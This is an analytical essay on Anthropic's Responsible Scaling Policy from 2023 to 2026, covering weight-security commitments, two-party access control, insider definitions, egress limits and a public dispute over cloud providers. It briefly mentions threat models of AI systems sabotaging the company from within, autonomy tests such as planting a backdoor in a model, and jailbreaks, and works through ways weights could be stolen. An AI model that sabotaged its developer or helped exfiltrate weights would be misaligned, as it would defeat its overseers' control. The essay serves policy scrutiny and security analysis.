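Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after the July post. The RSP is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic had recommended security practices in the post and reported that it was adopting them. It now promised to have certain practices in place before it trained more dangerous models. It rewrote those promises in October 2024 and narrowed them in May 2025, days before it first had to keep them.

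### How the policy works

The policy uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matches a degree of danger with a set of precautions:

- **ASL-1** covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- **ASL-2** covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. A model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at this level.
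- **ASL-3** covers models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show an early ability to copy themselves and operate without human help.

Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Under the policy's central promise, if tests show that a model is close to the next level, Anthropic must have that level's security in place before training continues, and must otherwise pause. A second set of precautions, against misuse by customers, applies before release. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, describe the required measures as those that would keep risk at an acceptable level.

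Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times below the level of real concern. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be 1.5 times below that level.

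Some of the tests had numerical pass marks. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, including writing a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the warning. This was a cautious standard, since a model with only a 10% chance of success on each try would pass a task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

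Anthropic also accounted for what a thief could do with a stolen model. It classified a model as ASL-3 if further training could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the original training cost. The limit would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. Anthropic acknowledged that this amount would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's trained refusals, so it could not cite those refusals as a reason to keep a model at ASL-2.

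After a warning, the policy allowed Anthropic to conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down access to its weights immediately and call in its chief executive and security chief to decide whether to delete the weights.

### The July proposals in version 1.0

An appendix to version 1.0 lists security commitments for ASL-2 and ASL-3 and ends with a link to the July post. Anthropic based both lists on RAND's forthcoming report on protecting weights. It named SSDF, SLSA and "multi-party controls" only in the ASL-3 list.

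The table compares the July proposals with these lists and with the ASL-3 standard that replaced the second list in October 2024.

| July 2023 proposal | Version 1.0, ASL-2 (models of the day) | Version 1.0, ASL-3 (more dangerous models) | Version 2.0, ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Not named | "Multi-party controls" as part of insider threat programmes | Not named |
| No persistent access | Not named, but access depends on job role | Not named, but access to weights is indirect | Not named, but Anthropic expects to minimise access to weights |
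| SSDF | Not named | Named | One of several frameworks to follow "where appropriate" |
| SLSA | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Partnership with government | Not included | Not included | Not in the security standard; a separate promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 |

In July, Anthropic had wanted two-party control on every system involved in developing and running frontier models, which by any ordinary definition included Claude 2. Under the September policy, however, Anthropic could have trained, stored and sold Claude 2 without two-party control. The practices it had described as under way became commitments only for models it had not yet built.

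Anthropic explained the difference by saying that merely possessing one of the models of the day did not pose a significant risk of catastrophe. This is consistent with Amodei's view that summer that the danger was two to three years away. Anthropic also wrote that it had already started on the ASL-3 measures, so the policy doesn't contradict the July claim of work in progress. But because it had not promised those measures for its current models, it could slow down or stop without breaking its word. The deadline was the first ASL-3 model, which Anthropic thought might come "in the next year or two" and which came after 20 months.

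In the policy's ASL-2 section, Anthropic extended the three promises on weights from the White House commitments to Claude 2, which the commitments had not covered. Anthropic also added more ordinary measures, such as regular reviews of suppliers, security training for all staff, and rules on where employees could keep copies of the weights.

Even for ASL-3 models, Anthropic promised less about two-party control in the policy than it had described in the post. It wrote only that insider threat programmes should "require multi-party controls", without saying which actions need a second person. Requiring two people to delete a backup would arguably satisfy that wording. Anthropic was more specific about SLSA, promising a secure build pipeline and digital signature checks at deployment, but it did not name an SLSA level.

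The ASL-3 list went further than the post in other ways. Staff would use the weights through controlled software instead of downloading them. Anthropic also promised central storage for sensitive weights, decoy systems to catch intruders, and a team with continuing access to designs and code that would test the company's defences by attacking them. Employees would learn training techniques only if they needed them for their work, which partly met the July aim of protecting research as well as weights.

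Neither list includes government partnership, partly because a company can't designate itself part of critical infrastructure or write federal purchasing rules. But Anthropic could have promised, for example, to report a theft of weights to the authorities, and did not. The closest commitment concerned the release of ASL-3 models. Anthropic would exchange information with other laboratories about vulnerabilities and incidents, including threats to national security, and would work with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases of attempted misuse.

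Anthropic promised that its contracts with companies that distribute its models would require them to follow the same or similar safety measures, including security. This promise resembles its procurement idea. It would protect copies of Claude on a partner's servers, but not competitors' models.

### From listed measures to criteria

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It redefined an ASL as a set of precautions rather than a type of model. It also defined dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and stated which precautions each one required. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need ASL-3 measures for both security and deployment. A model that could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher would need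 at least ASL-3 security.

Anthropic removed the list of ASL-3 security measures and set a general standard instead. It had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. To show this, it would have to meet four criteria:

1. identify the likely attackers, what they want and how they might get it;
2. follow established security frameworks on access, software supply chains, monitoring and staffing, and extend them where necessary;
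3. plan audits of the security programme and report the findings to management; and
4. document how models on other companies' systems meet the same criteria.

Anthropic kept SSDF under the second criterion, in a list of guidance that also included RAND's report. It removed SLSA and multi-party controls from the text, although it still expected to use some of the methods behind SLSA, such as checking that files are unaltered and that only trusted programs run.

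The new text was more precise about attackers. It covered political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with general methods. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources. In version 1.0, Anthropic had promised that even states could not steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense". The promise was vague, but it covered the attackers who had most concerned the company in July 2023. Version 2.0 dropped it for states that target Anthropic specifically.

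Anthropic also reduced a commitment that applied to its existing models. In version 1.0, it had promised to monitor for distillation attacks. It later removed this commitment from the ASL-2 standard because it judged that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. By 2026, it was asking Congress for help against the same kind of attack.

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a "non-binding" description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on a separate web page, which included the measures it had taken out of the policy. It planned to use multi-party authorization and compulsory code review to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". To get temporary access, an employee would need to respond to a prompt on a hardware device, give a justification and get another employee's approval. Anthropic also mentioned SLSA and provenance records.

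This is the July design in more detail than Anthropic had given before, with the hardware device added. It is also a plan to remove persistent access, written 15 months after Anthropic said it was implementing two-party controls. Anthropic said many of the planned measures were already in place but didn't say which, so an outsider couldn't tell whether anyone still had persistent access.

In version 1.0, Anthropic had also promised that once RAND's report was out, it would provide fuller lists of the security measures it had implemented at both levels. RAND published the report in May 2024. The October page came closest to such a list for ASL-3, but it included planned measures as well as finished ones and was expressly not a commitment.

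### The argument over flexibility

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the revision as "a more flexible and nuanced approach". Anthropic argued that a detailed rule can become outdated and then divert effort from better work. For example, a requirement to test every three months had led its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of improving their methods, so it changed the interval to six months. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted to adapt its security safeguards as it learned more about the risks and possible protections.

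Its evidence for this came from testing. Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0 in the first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced the placeholder tasks without updating the policy, left out some standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold margin. None of these involved a security measure. Anthropic gave no example of SSDF, SLSA or multi-party control preventing the use of something better.

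The general argument for flexibility in security is still fairly strong. A company that follows a fixed list may spend money on the listed measures while attackers use a route the list omits. One reader who compared the two ASL-3 texts online first criticised the new one as too vague, then changed his mind because he decided that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, so committing to particular ones would waste resources. He added that a strong version of the new approach would need outside auditors.

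Another critic, commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong, argued that the "if" now depended on the judgement of Amodei and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. The critic wrote that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release a model because holding it back could put the company at risk. Another commenter replied that version 1.0 had not fixed its tests in advance either, and that the two executives could only accept or reject a report arguing that a model was below a threshold. The critic retracted those two points but maintained that a pass mark, such as half the tasks, had been more objective than an internal process the public could not see.

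The commenter who defended the policy found a different weakness, the lack of a time limit on interim measures. Anthropic could use these if a model turned out to need ASL-3 precautions that the company could not put in place at once, as long as they gave "the same level of assurance". It could, for example, keep the weights on an isolated network. But Anthropic promised not to train an equally or more capable model until it met the full security standard, which gave it a good reason to replace interim security measures soon.

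The critics are right that the new text on two-party control was harder to check. Under version 1.0, an auditor could ask whether Anthropic had multi-party controls and expect a yes or no, even if the term was loose. The phrase "highly protected" in version 2.0 offers no such test. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic has met the standard, then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help oversee the company.

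Anthropic added some checks in return. It would write a report on its safeguards, publish a summary when it released a model, and seek comments from outside experts. It expected the audits to include independent testing by well-known specialists, but only management was guaranteed to see the results. About once a year, an outside reviewer would assess whether Anthropic had followed the policy's procedures. The review would not cover whether the security was effective, so a company could pass by writing a thorough report on a weak system.

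The one numerical requirement was also easy to meet. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security and "security-adjacent" work. The low end of that range matches the percentage in RAND's third level. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that it was already at around 8%.

### Which insiders the standard covers

In versions 2.0 and 2.1 (31 March 2025) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic included employees among the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. In a footnote to both versions, Anthropic said this security would reduce "most insider risk" but not the risk from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government or under pressure from one.

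Six weeks later, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May. In the revised footnote, it promised controls only against "basic insider risk", the risk from an insider who "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems ...". The standard does not cover sophisticated insider risk, which comes from someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems, or risk from any insider whom a state has compromised.

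"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, not their skill. An average engineer who can request four hours on a server that holds the weights is a sophisticated insider, while even a highly skilled hacker counts as basic if they work in the sales department.

Two-party control is meant for people like that engineer, who would have to ask a coworker before reaching the weights. But the standard's definition excludes her because she can make that request. If a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them can request access, its insider controls have to work against only the other 900. Those 900 can't make a request for a coworker to judge, so Anthropic could meet the insider part of the standard without two-party control, as long as the 900 couldn't get in some other way.

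The old exception excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but since 14 May either condition has been enough. The standard therefore no longer covers a sophisticated engineer who steals the weights out of anger or for money, without any government behind her. It is less clear whether it covers an engineer bribed by organised crime, which remains on the list of covered attackers, because the engineer might also count as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic did not explain which rule applies, though the footnote suggests that the bribed engineer is excluded.

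The two definitions also overlap. An engineer who can request access but has no active grant fits the first because she doesn't currently have access, and the second because she can request it. Anthropic presumably meant the first definition to exclude her, since otherwise it would exclude people only while they hold a grant.

Two-party control can still help Anthropic meet the rest of the standard. The standard covers outsiders such as a criminal who steals the engineer's password, and requiring a coworker's approval makes that password less useful. But Anthropic could also defend against that criminal in other ways, such as with hardware keys, which would not protect against the engineer herself.

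The footnote's mention of persistent access is awkward for Anthropic, because in 2023 it described a design in which "no person has persistent access" to production-critical environments. If it had fully applied that design, nobody at the company would fit the first half of the definition of a sophisticated insider. The footnote doesn't prove that anybody did, because Anthropic may have wanted a definition that covered every possible case, including staff at a cloud partner, and "systems that process model weights" may not be exactly the same systems as those in the 2023 post. Still, Anthropic had listed the removal of persistent access among its plans seven months before the May 2025 policy, and it did not say in that policy that it had finished.

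### Anthropic's reason for the change

Anthropic explained the revision in the policy's changelog. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considered this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much. For models that can do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

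The comparison with jailbreaks is partly reasonable, because anyone with an internet connection can try to jailbreak Claude, while only a small number of employees can try to steal it. But a single theft can also give large numbers of people an unguarded model if the thief puts the weights online, as the LLaMA leak showed in 2023. Anthropic cannot recall the weights once they are published, though it can fix a jailbreak it discovers.

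Even a small group of people can also pose a considerable risk. If each of 100 employees had a 0.1% chance per year of attempting a theft, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 9.5%. These numbers are assumptions, and Anthropic published none of its own. The argument from jailbreaks would also weaken the case for protecting the weights against criminals, which Anthropic's standard still required.

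Anthropic's reason for excluding certain outside attackers also doesn't apply to insiders. It excluded states that target the company because it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. But an engineer who stole the weights could sell them to a group that the standard is supposed to stop.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, according to *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025) by ARI, a US policy group. The revision had taken effect eight days earlier. The timing invites the criticism that Anthropic lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. A promise to have protections ready before building a dangerous model is worth much less if the company can remove one when the model is nearly finished. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its policy page. The change was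 short, but it excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights from the requirement.

The policy allowed the change, provided that the board approved it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and that Anthropic published it, with a record of what was different, before it took effect. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which someone at Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity when version 3.0 appeared in 2026, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily get the impression that it had given up that ability. This is accurate, but it limits how much reassurance an outsider could take from any version of the text.

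In its report on activating ASL-3 that month, Anthropic listed "two-party authorization systems" among its security measures, although its policy no longer named that control and its insider requirement could be met without it. The narrower requirement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had weaker controls.

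## Two-party control in operation from May 2025, and the dispute over compliance

Anthropic described two-party control as a working system on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. Its earlier public statements had described the control as work in progress or as part of a plan. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports how the company meets the ASL-3 standard, and about a third of its 25 pages concern security. A footnote to the passage on two-party control cites the July 2023 post.

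Anthropic called the activation a precaution because it had not determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, and it kept the option of removing the measures later. The standard was still binding because Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is well below it. Anthropic therefore can't answer complaints about its compliance by saying it adopted the standard voluntarily.

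### How an employee gets access to the weights

An employee who needs the weights first proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device she plugs into her computer or taps against it. She then gives a justification, and a second party must authorise the request when she makes it. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. In October 2024, Anthropic had listed these steps as planned.

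The key prevents someone who has stolen only an employee's password from even filing a request, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or an attacker who controls someone's laptop.

Anthropic said that with two-party control, a compromise of any one account is "less likely to result in exposure to model weights", and that its security team has less activity to monitor. It did not say how long a grant of access lasts, how many people can request one, how often approvers refuse, or what happens in an emergency.

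The system's start date is also unclear. Anthropic listed the system among the improvements it had made for ASL-3, but elsewhere in the report mentioned its "continued use of two-party control". Anthropic also wrote that the system "automates the requirement" for approval, so it may have replaced a manual procedure. Outsiders can't tell how much of the control existed in July 2023, when Anthropic said it was implementing it.

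The 2025 rule is narrower than Anthropic's 2023 proposal, which called for two-party control on every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. The 2025 rule covers employees who need access to model weights. As described, it would not stop an engineer from logging in alone to a machine that holds only training data.

The narrower rule suits a standard about the theft of model weights, because it covers the weights themselves, which a thief would most want. It protects less against sabotage, because an insider could damage a model through its training data without requesting the weights. Anthropic said its wider security programme also protects cloud infrastructure, customer data and other intellectual property, but did not say that access to any of these requires a second person's approval.

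The two-party rule may not cover all of Anthropic's models. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model released alongside Opus 4, stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic did not say whether employees need the same approval to access Sonnet 4's weights.

### Code, laptops and security staff

Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 new controls and described a few in some detail. Several address ways someone could reach the model weights without requesting access, such as by changing the software around the weights.

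Engineers must use a cryptographic key to sign every commit, or saved change, to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. This makes it harder for an intruder to pass off a change as an engineer's work. A dishonest engineer can still sign her own malicious change, so stopping her depends on review. Anthropic requires additional reviews for "some changes" and makes particular teams responsible for the most critical code. It was already using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, a year before Clinton described AI agents reviewing most of the company's code.

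Anthropic also said its build pipeline checks signatures using the SLSA framework, which suggests at least level 2, but it named no level.

Staff devices can run only programs on an approved list, which makes it harder for malicious software to wait on an engineer's laptop until the engineer is granted access. Anthropic claimed only that the list and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker can sometimes get around such a list by misusing a program on it.

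Security and "security-adjacent" staff made up 5.2% of Anthropic's employees, down from the roughly 8% it had reported a year earlier and just within the 5–10% it had expected the standard to require. The number of security staff may still have grown. At these percentages, a company that grew from 500 to 1,000 employees would have gone from 40 security staff to 52, but it would also have had twice as many accounts and laptops to protect. Anthropic gave no headcount, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether its security team kept up with the company's growth.

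### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic described most of its measures as established practice elsewhere, but called one of them, egress bandwidth control, experimental. This control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, an approach RAND had recommended a year earlier. Anthropic explained in its announcement that a model's size can help the defender, since a thief has to move a very large file.

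Copying a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The table also shows a copy that the thief has first shrunk to a quarter of its size through quantization.

| Limit on outbound data | Full model (2 terabytes) | Shrunken copy (500 gigabytes) |
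|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit works even when the thief bypasses the approval system, for example through a flaw in the server's software, because the thief still has to send the weights out over the network.

It also limits how much a dishonest engineer can copy after a coworker approves her request. During a four-hour grant, she could copy 90% of the model (1.8 terabytes) at 1 gigabit a second, but less than a thousandth of it (1.8 gigabytes) at 1 megabit a second.

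Slowing a thief down helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. If the security team has a 5% chance of detecting it each day, the thief has less than a 0.01% chance of finishing the 185-day copy undetected, but about a 9% chance of finishing the 46-day one. A limit that looks very safe for the full model may be much less safe if the thief shrinks the model first.

Legitimate traffic makes it hard to set a low limit. If a reply to a customer takes 5 kilobytes, 1 megabit a second allows only 25 replies a second. A service that sends 10,000 replies a second needs 400 megabits a second, and a thief who could hide the weights in an extra 1% of traffic would need about 46 days to steal them. The developer also has to send whole models to the data centres where customers use them, so at least one approved route must carry the full file reasonably quickly. A thief who gained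 control of that route would avoid the limit.

Anthropic did not publish its traffic limits or the size of any model, and it called the controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing a model before detection would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. It said that so far the work had mainly forced it to understand how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It added that it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Crouse reported Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards make theft significantly more difficult, but did not mention that the traffic limits were preliminary.

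### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report is a self-assessment, since the policy leaves Anthropic to decide whether its own safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic wrote that it believes its measures against misuse by customers meet it. It implied the same about security by saying it had implemented the standard, but it did not state that belief in its discussion of security, which goes straight to planned improvements.

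Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions". It did not name the auditors, publish their findings or say which suggestions it had adopted. A design review also can't show whether staff follow the controls in practice.

It also listed four security and AI management certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Such a test is better evidence than a review of a plan. But companies largely choose which controls the auditor tests, and Anthropic did not say whether two-party control over weights was among them.

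Anthropic's list of planned improvements starts with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", an admission that some existed. For example, someone might keep standing permission because a research tool can't work with temporary access until engineers rewrite it. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were or whether any involved model weights.

A few exceptions could raise the risk substantially. In the earlier example of 100 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise per year, two-party control reduced the yearly risk of exposure from 63% to 4.9%. If ten of those accounts kept persistent access, the risk would rise to 13.5%, and most of it would come from those ten.

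The admission also makes the report more believable, since a company interested only in publicity would probably have left it out. Many employees would know if the access system didn't exist, and Anthropic lets staff report possible violations of the policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer works for the company, so the public might never hear of a complaint. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic had a working approval system in May 2025, but it is much less clear how much of the access to its weights went through that system.

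### The argument about cloud providers

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which means that those companies' data centres hold copies of the weights. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this probably put Anthropic in violation of its own policy. He had sent Anthropic a version of the argument one or two months earlier, and published it when Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, relied on four premises:

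1. Anthropic has committed to being highly protected against corporate espionage teams, including any at its cloud providers.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

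Anthropic's approval system gives little protection against this attack, because a technician at Amazon doesn't need an Anthropic employee's permission to open a server. Limits on outbound traffic may not help either, because the thief's employer runs the data centre's network and somebody could carry the weights out on a storage device.

The defence would have to come from the cloud provider. Anthropic said its partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insider threats, audit logs, code review by several people and approval of access to deployed models. These controls could well stop a technician acting alone. They are less reliable against an executive who can give orders to the technician, the approver and the person who keeps the logs, which is why Habryka's scenario depends on an executive's support.

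Habryka inferred the second premise from the long list of regions where the providers offer Claude, and it is very plausible. He also guessed that Anthropic probably had neither its own cameras nor tamper-proof records of who had physically handled the machines. Few cloud customers have either. Most of the later argument was about the first premise.

### Who counts as an insider

The policy in force at the time listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It excluded sophisticated insiders, defined by their access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's commitment therefore covered a data-centre manager at Google if he counted as a member of another company's espionage team, but not if he counted as an insider.

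Commenting on Habryka's post, Clinton said that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exception for cloud providers. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, and said he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the policy change of 14 May, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

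Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also wrote that the attack was outside the policy's scope because of the May change. His answer is compatible with Clinton's first reply, since Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere with the same exclusions. But in that case Clinton's assurance about cloud environments did not cover the attack Habryka had described.

Habryka thought that "insiders" clearly meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He said he had discussed the question with five to fifteen people and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found the company's reading natural. He also cited answers from several AI models that matched his reading. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic intended, and Habryka chose whom to ask. But Anthropic wrote the policy partly to inform the public, so it matters if outside readers consistently understand it differently from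 the company.

Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported his wider reading of "insider". He argued that everybody with authorised access belongs in one category because they are hard to defend against for the same reasons, wherever they work. A company also has its own reasons to keep that group small and check its members. One commenter searched RAND's report on model weights for the word and found "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which leaves room for other people, but noted that RAND almost always mentioned only employees.

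The number of people excluded depends heavily on the definition. Habryka estimated that the wider reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and expected most people who fit the definition to work at Anthropic.

Habryka counted people who could physically or digitally reach machines that process the weights, as the policy's wording suggests, while Karnofsky had assumed that a sophisticated insider needed authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't know why the policy used the broader wording, even after asking around.

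Karnofsky's clarification weakened his original answer. On his reading, a data-centre manager who can walk up to a server but isn't authorised to use the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so the standard has to stop that manager. Karnofsky accepted this and, instead of saying that such people were excluded, said his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them and was broadly meeting the standard. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

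The policy's text mostly supports Habryka. Its footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and a separate section calls for Anthropic to document how models in partners' data centres will meet the same criteria. A reader would reasonably conclude that a cloud provider's staff are outsiders whom the standard covers.

Another exclusion might help Anthropic more than the one for insiders. The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks using previously unknown software flaws. Habryka thought the cloud companies did not belong in this group, partly because this theft would need no such attack. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, not the method it would use, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft surely have the money and skill. His stronger objection is that if these companies qualify, many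 others might too, which makes it difficult to keep the list to about ten. Karnofsky relied on the exclusion for insiders instead.

### Whether anyone could or would take the weights

A server can keep the weights encrypted in storage, but the chips must decrypt them to compute a reply. Someone with unlimited physical access could try to read them from memory or from the connections between components. Habryka noted that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to make this much harder, and inferred that Anthropic's providers did not yet meet those recommendations. The paper is some evidence for that, but a company can recommend measures to its industry that it has already arranged for itself.

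Another commenter objected that being close to a machine does not give someone access to its data. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers have a long history of defeating such protections once they have the hardware. He thought a moderately skilled team could recover the weights from a typical machine running Claude.

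Both could be right, because blocking an administrator's login doesn't necessarily stop a team that attaches equipment to the circuit board. Neither reported a test on a server that runs Claude. The fourth premise is therefore a plausible expert judgement, which Habryka qualified with "probably".

Karnofsky also doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft at anything like the current level of AI. Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a capable team, and about a 6% chance that one would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

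A low chance that someone will try to steal the weights is a good reason not to spend much on preventing theft. It doesn't show that Anthropic met the standard, which is about how well the company is protected against such attempts. Anthropic could have removed cloud providers from the list of attackers on the grounds that they had little reason to steal the weights.

Karnofsky worried mainly that individuals or small groups would use models at this level for terrorism, and he thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that risk. A theft by Google would add little to it unless Google's copy leaked. This is a sensible argument about priorities, but it would also justify leaving corporate espionage out of the policy, and Anthropic had kept it in.

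Habryka added a more serious accusation in a postscript. He thought the arrangement with Microsoft might let many ordinary outside attackers reach the weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Google's or Amazon's. The standard requires protection against criminal hackers, so if he were right, Anthropic would be violating it however "insider" was defined. But his only evidence was Microsoft's general reputation, and he said he was "really not confident".

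### What evidence would decide the dispute

A dated internal document showing how Anthropic defined "insider" when it changed the policy in May 2025 would settle what the company meant, but it would not make the published wording any clearer to people who had relied on it.

Knowing how many partner employees are authorised to access the weights, and in what roles, would show how much the exclusion covers. If a provider authorises only five engineers, for example, the standard still covers almost all of its staff, including its executives. If its senior executives also count as authorised, the exclusion covers the people with the strongest motive.

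A physical test would provide the best evidence for everyone the standard still covers. An independent team could take a server configured exactly like those that run Claude, load it with worthless weights, and try to extract them with the access a data-centre manager would have. If the team succeeded in a few days, that would be strong evidence that Anthropic had not met the standard as Habryka reads it, while failure after several months would support Karnofsky's impression. The team would also need to test whether an executive could redirect a copy of the weights to a different machine, an attack Habryka mentioned that doesn't involve opening a server.

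Anthropic should already have some of the evidence, because its policy required it to document how models in partners' data centres met the standard. It could let an outside auditor compare that documentation with the machines and publish only the conclusion. Habryka accepted that publishing the details might help attackers, so a credible auditor's verdict would be more realistic than full disclosure.

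He also suggested changes to the text. He preferred an explicit exclusion for major cloud providers or, failing that, a different word for the excluded people, or at least a clear definition of "insider". He did not consider Anthropic's use of cloud providers especially reckless, and wrote that he cared mainly about whether the policy meant anything at all. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version, and that the exchange had added to his doubts about including so much specific detail in the policy.

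## The 2026 policy rewrite and that year's security incidents

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, it had promised to put certain protections in place before it trained or released a dangerous model. It now relies mainly on plans, public goals and regular reports. Two months after the rewrite, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using one of Anthropic's restricted models. By then, the company had started a large effort to improve its security.

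### From a required standard to a plan

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists four danger thresholds and gives two sets of measures for each. It plans to carry out one set whatever its competitors do. It recommends the other set for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following those measures alone. The table shows the parts that concern security.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
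|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Help better-resourced teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more types of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4, meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state groups |
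| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Describe its monitoring and the level of risk in regular reports | Restricted access, code review and monitoring of AI systems |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research into extreme security, and comprehensive monitoring of AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on insiders at every level |

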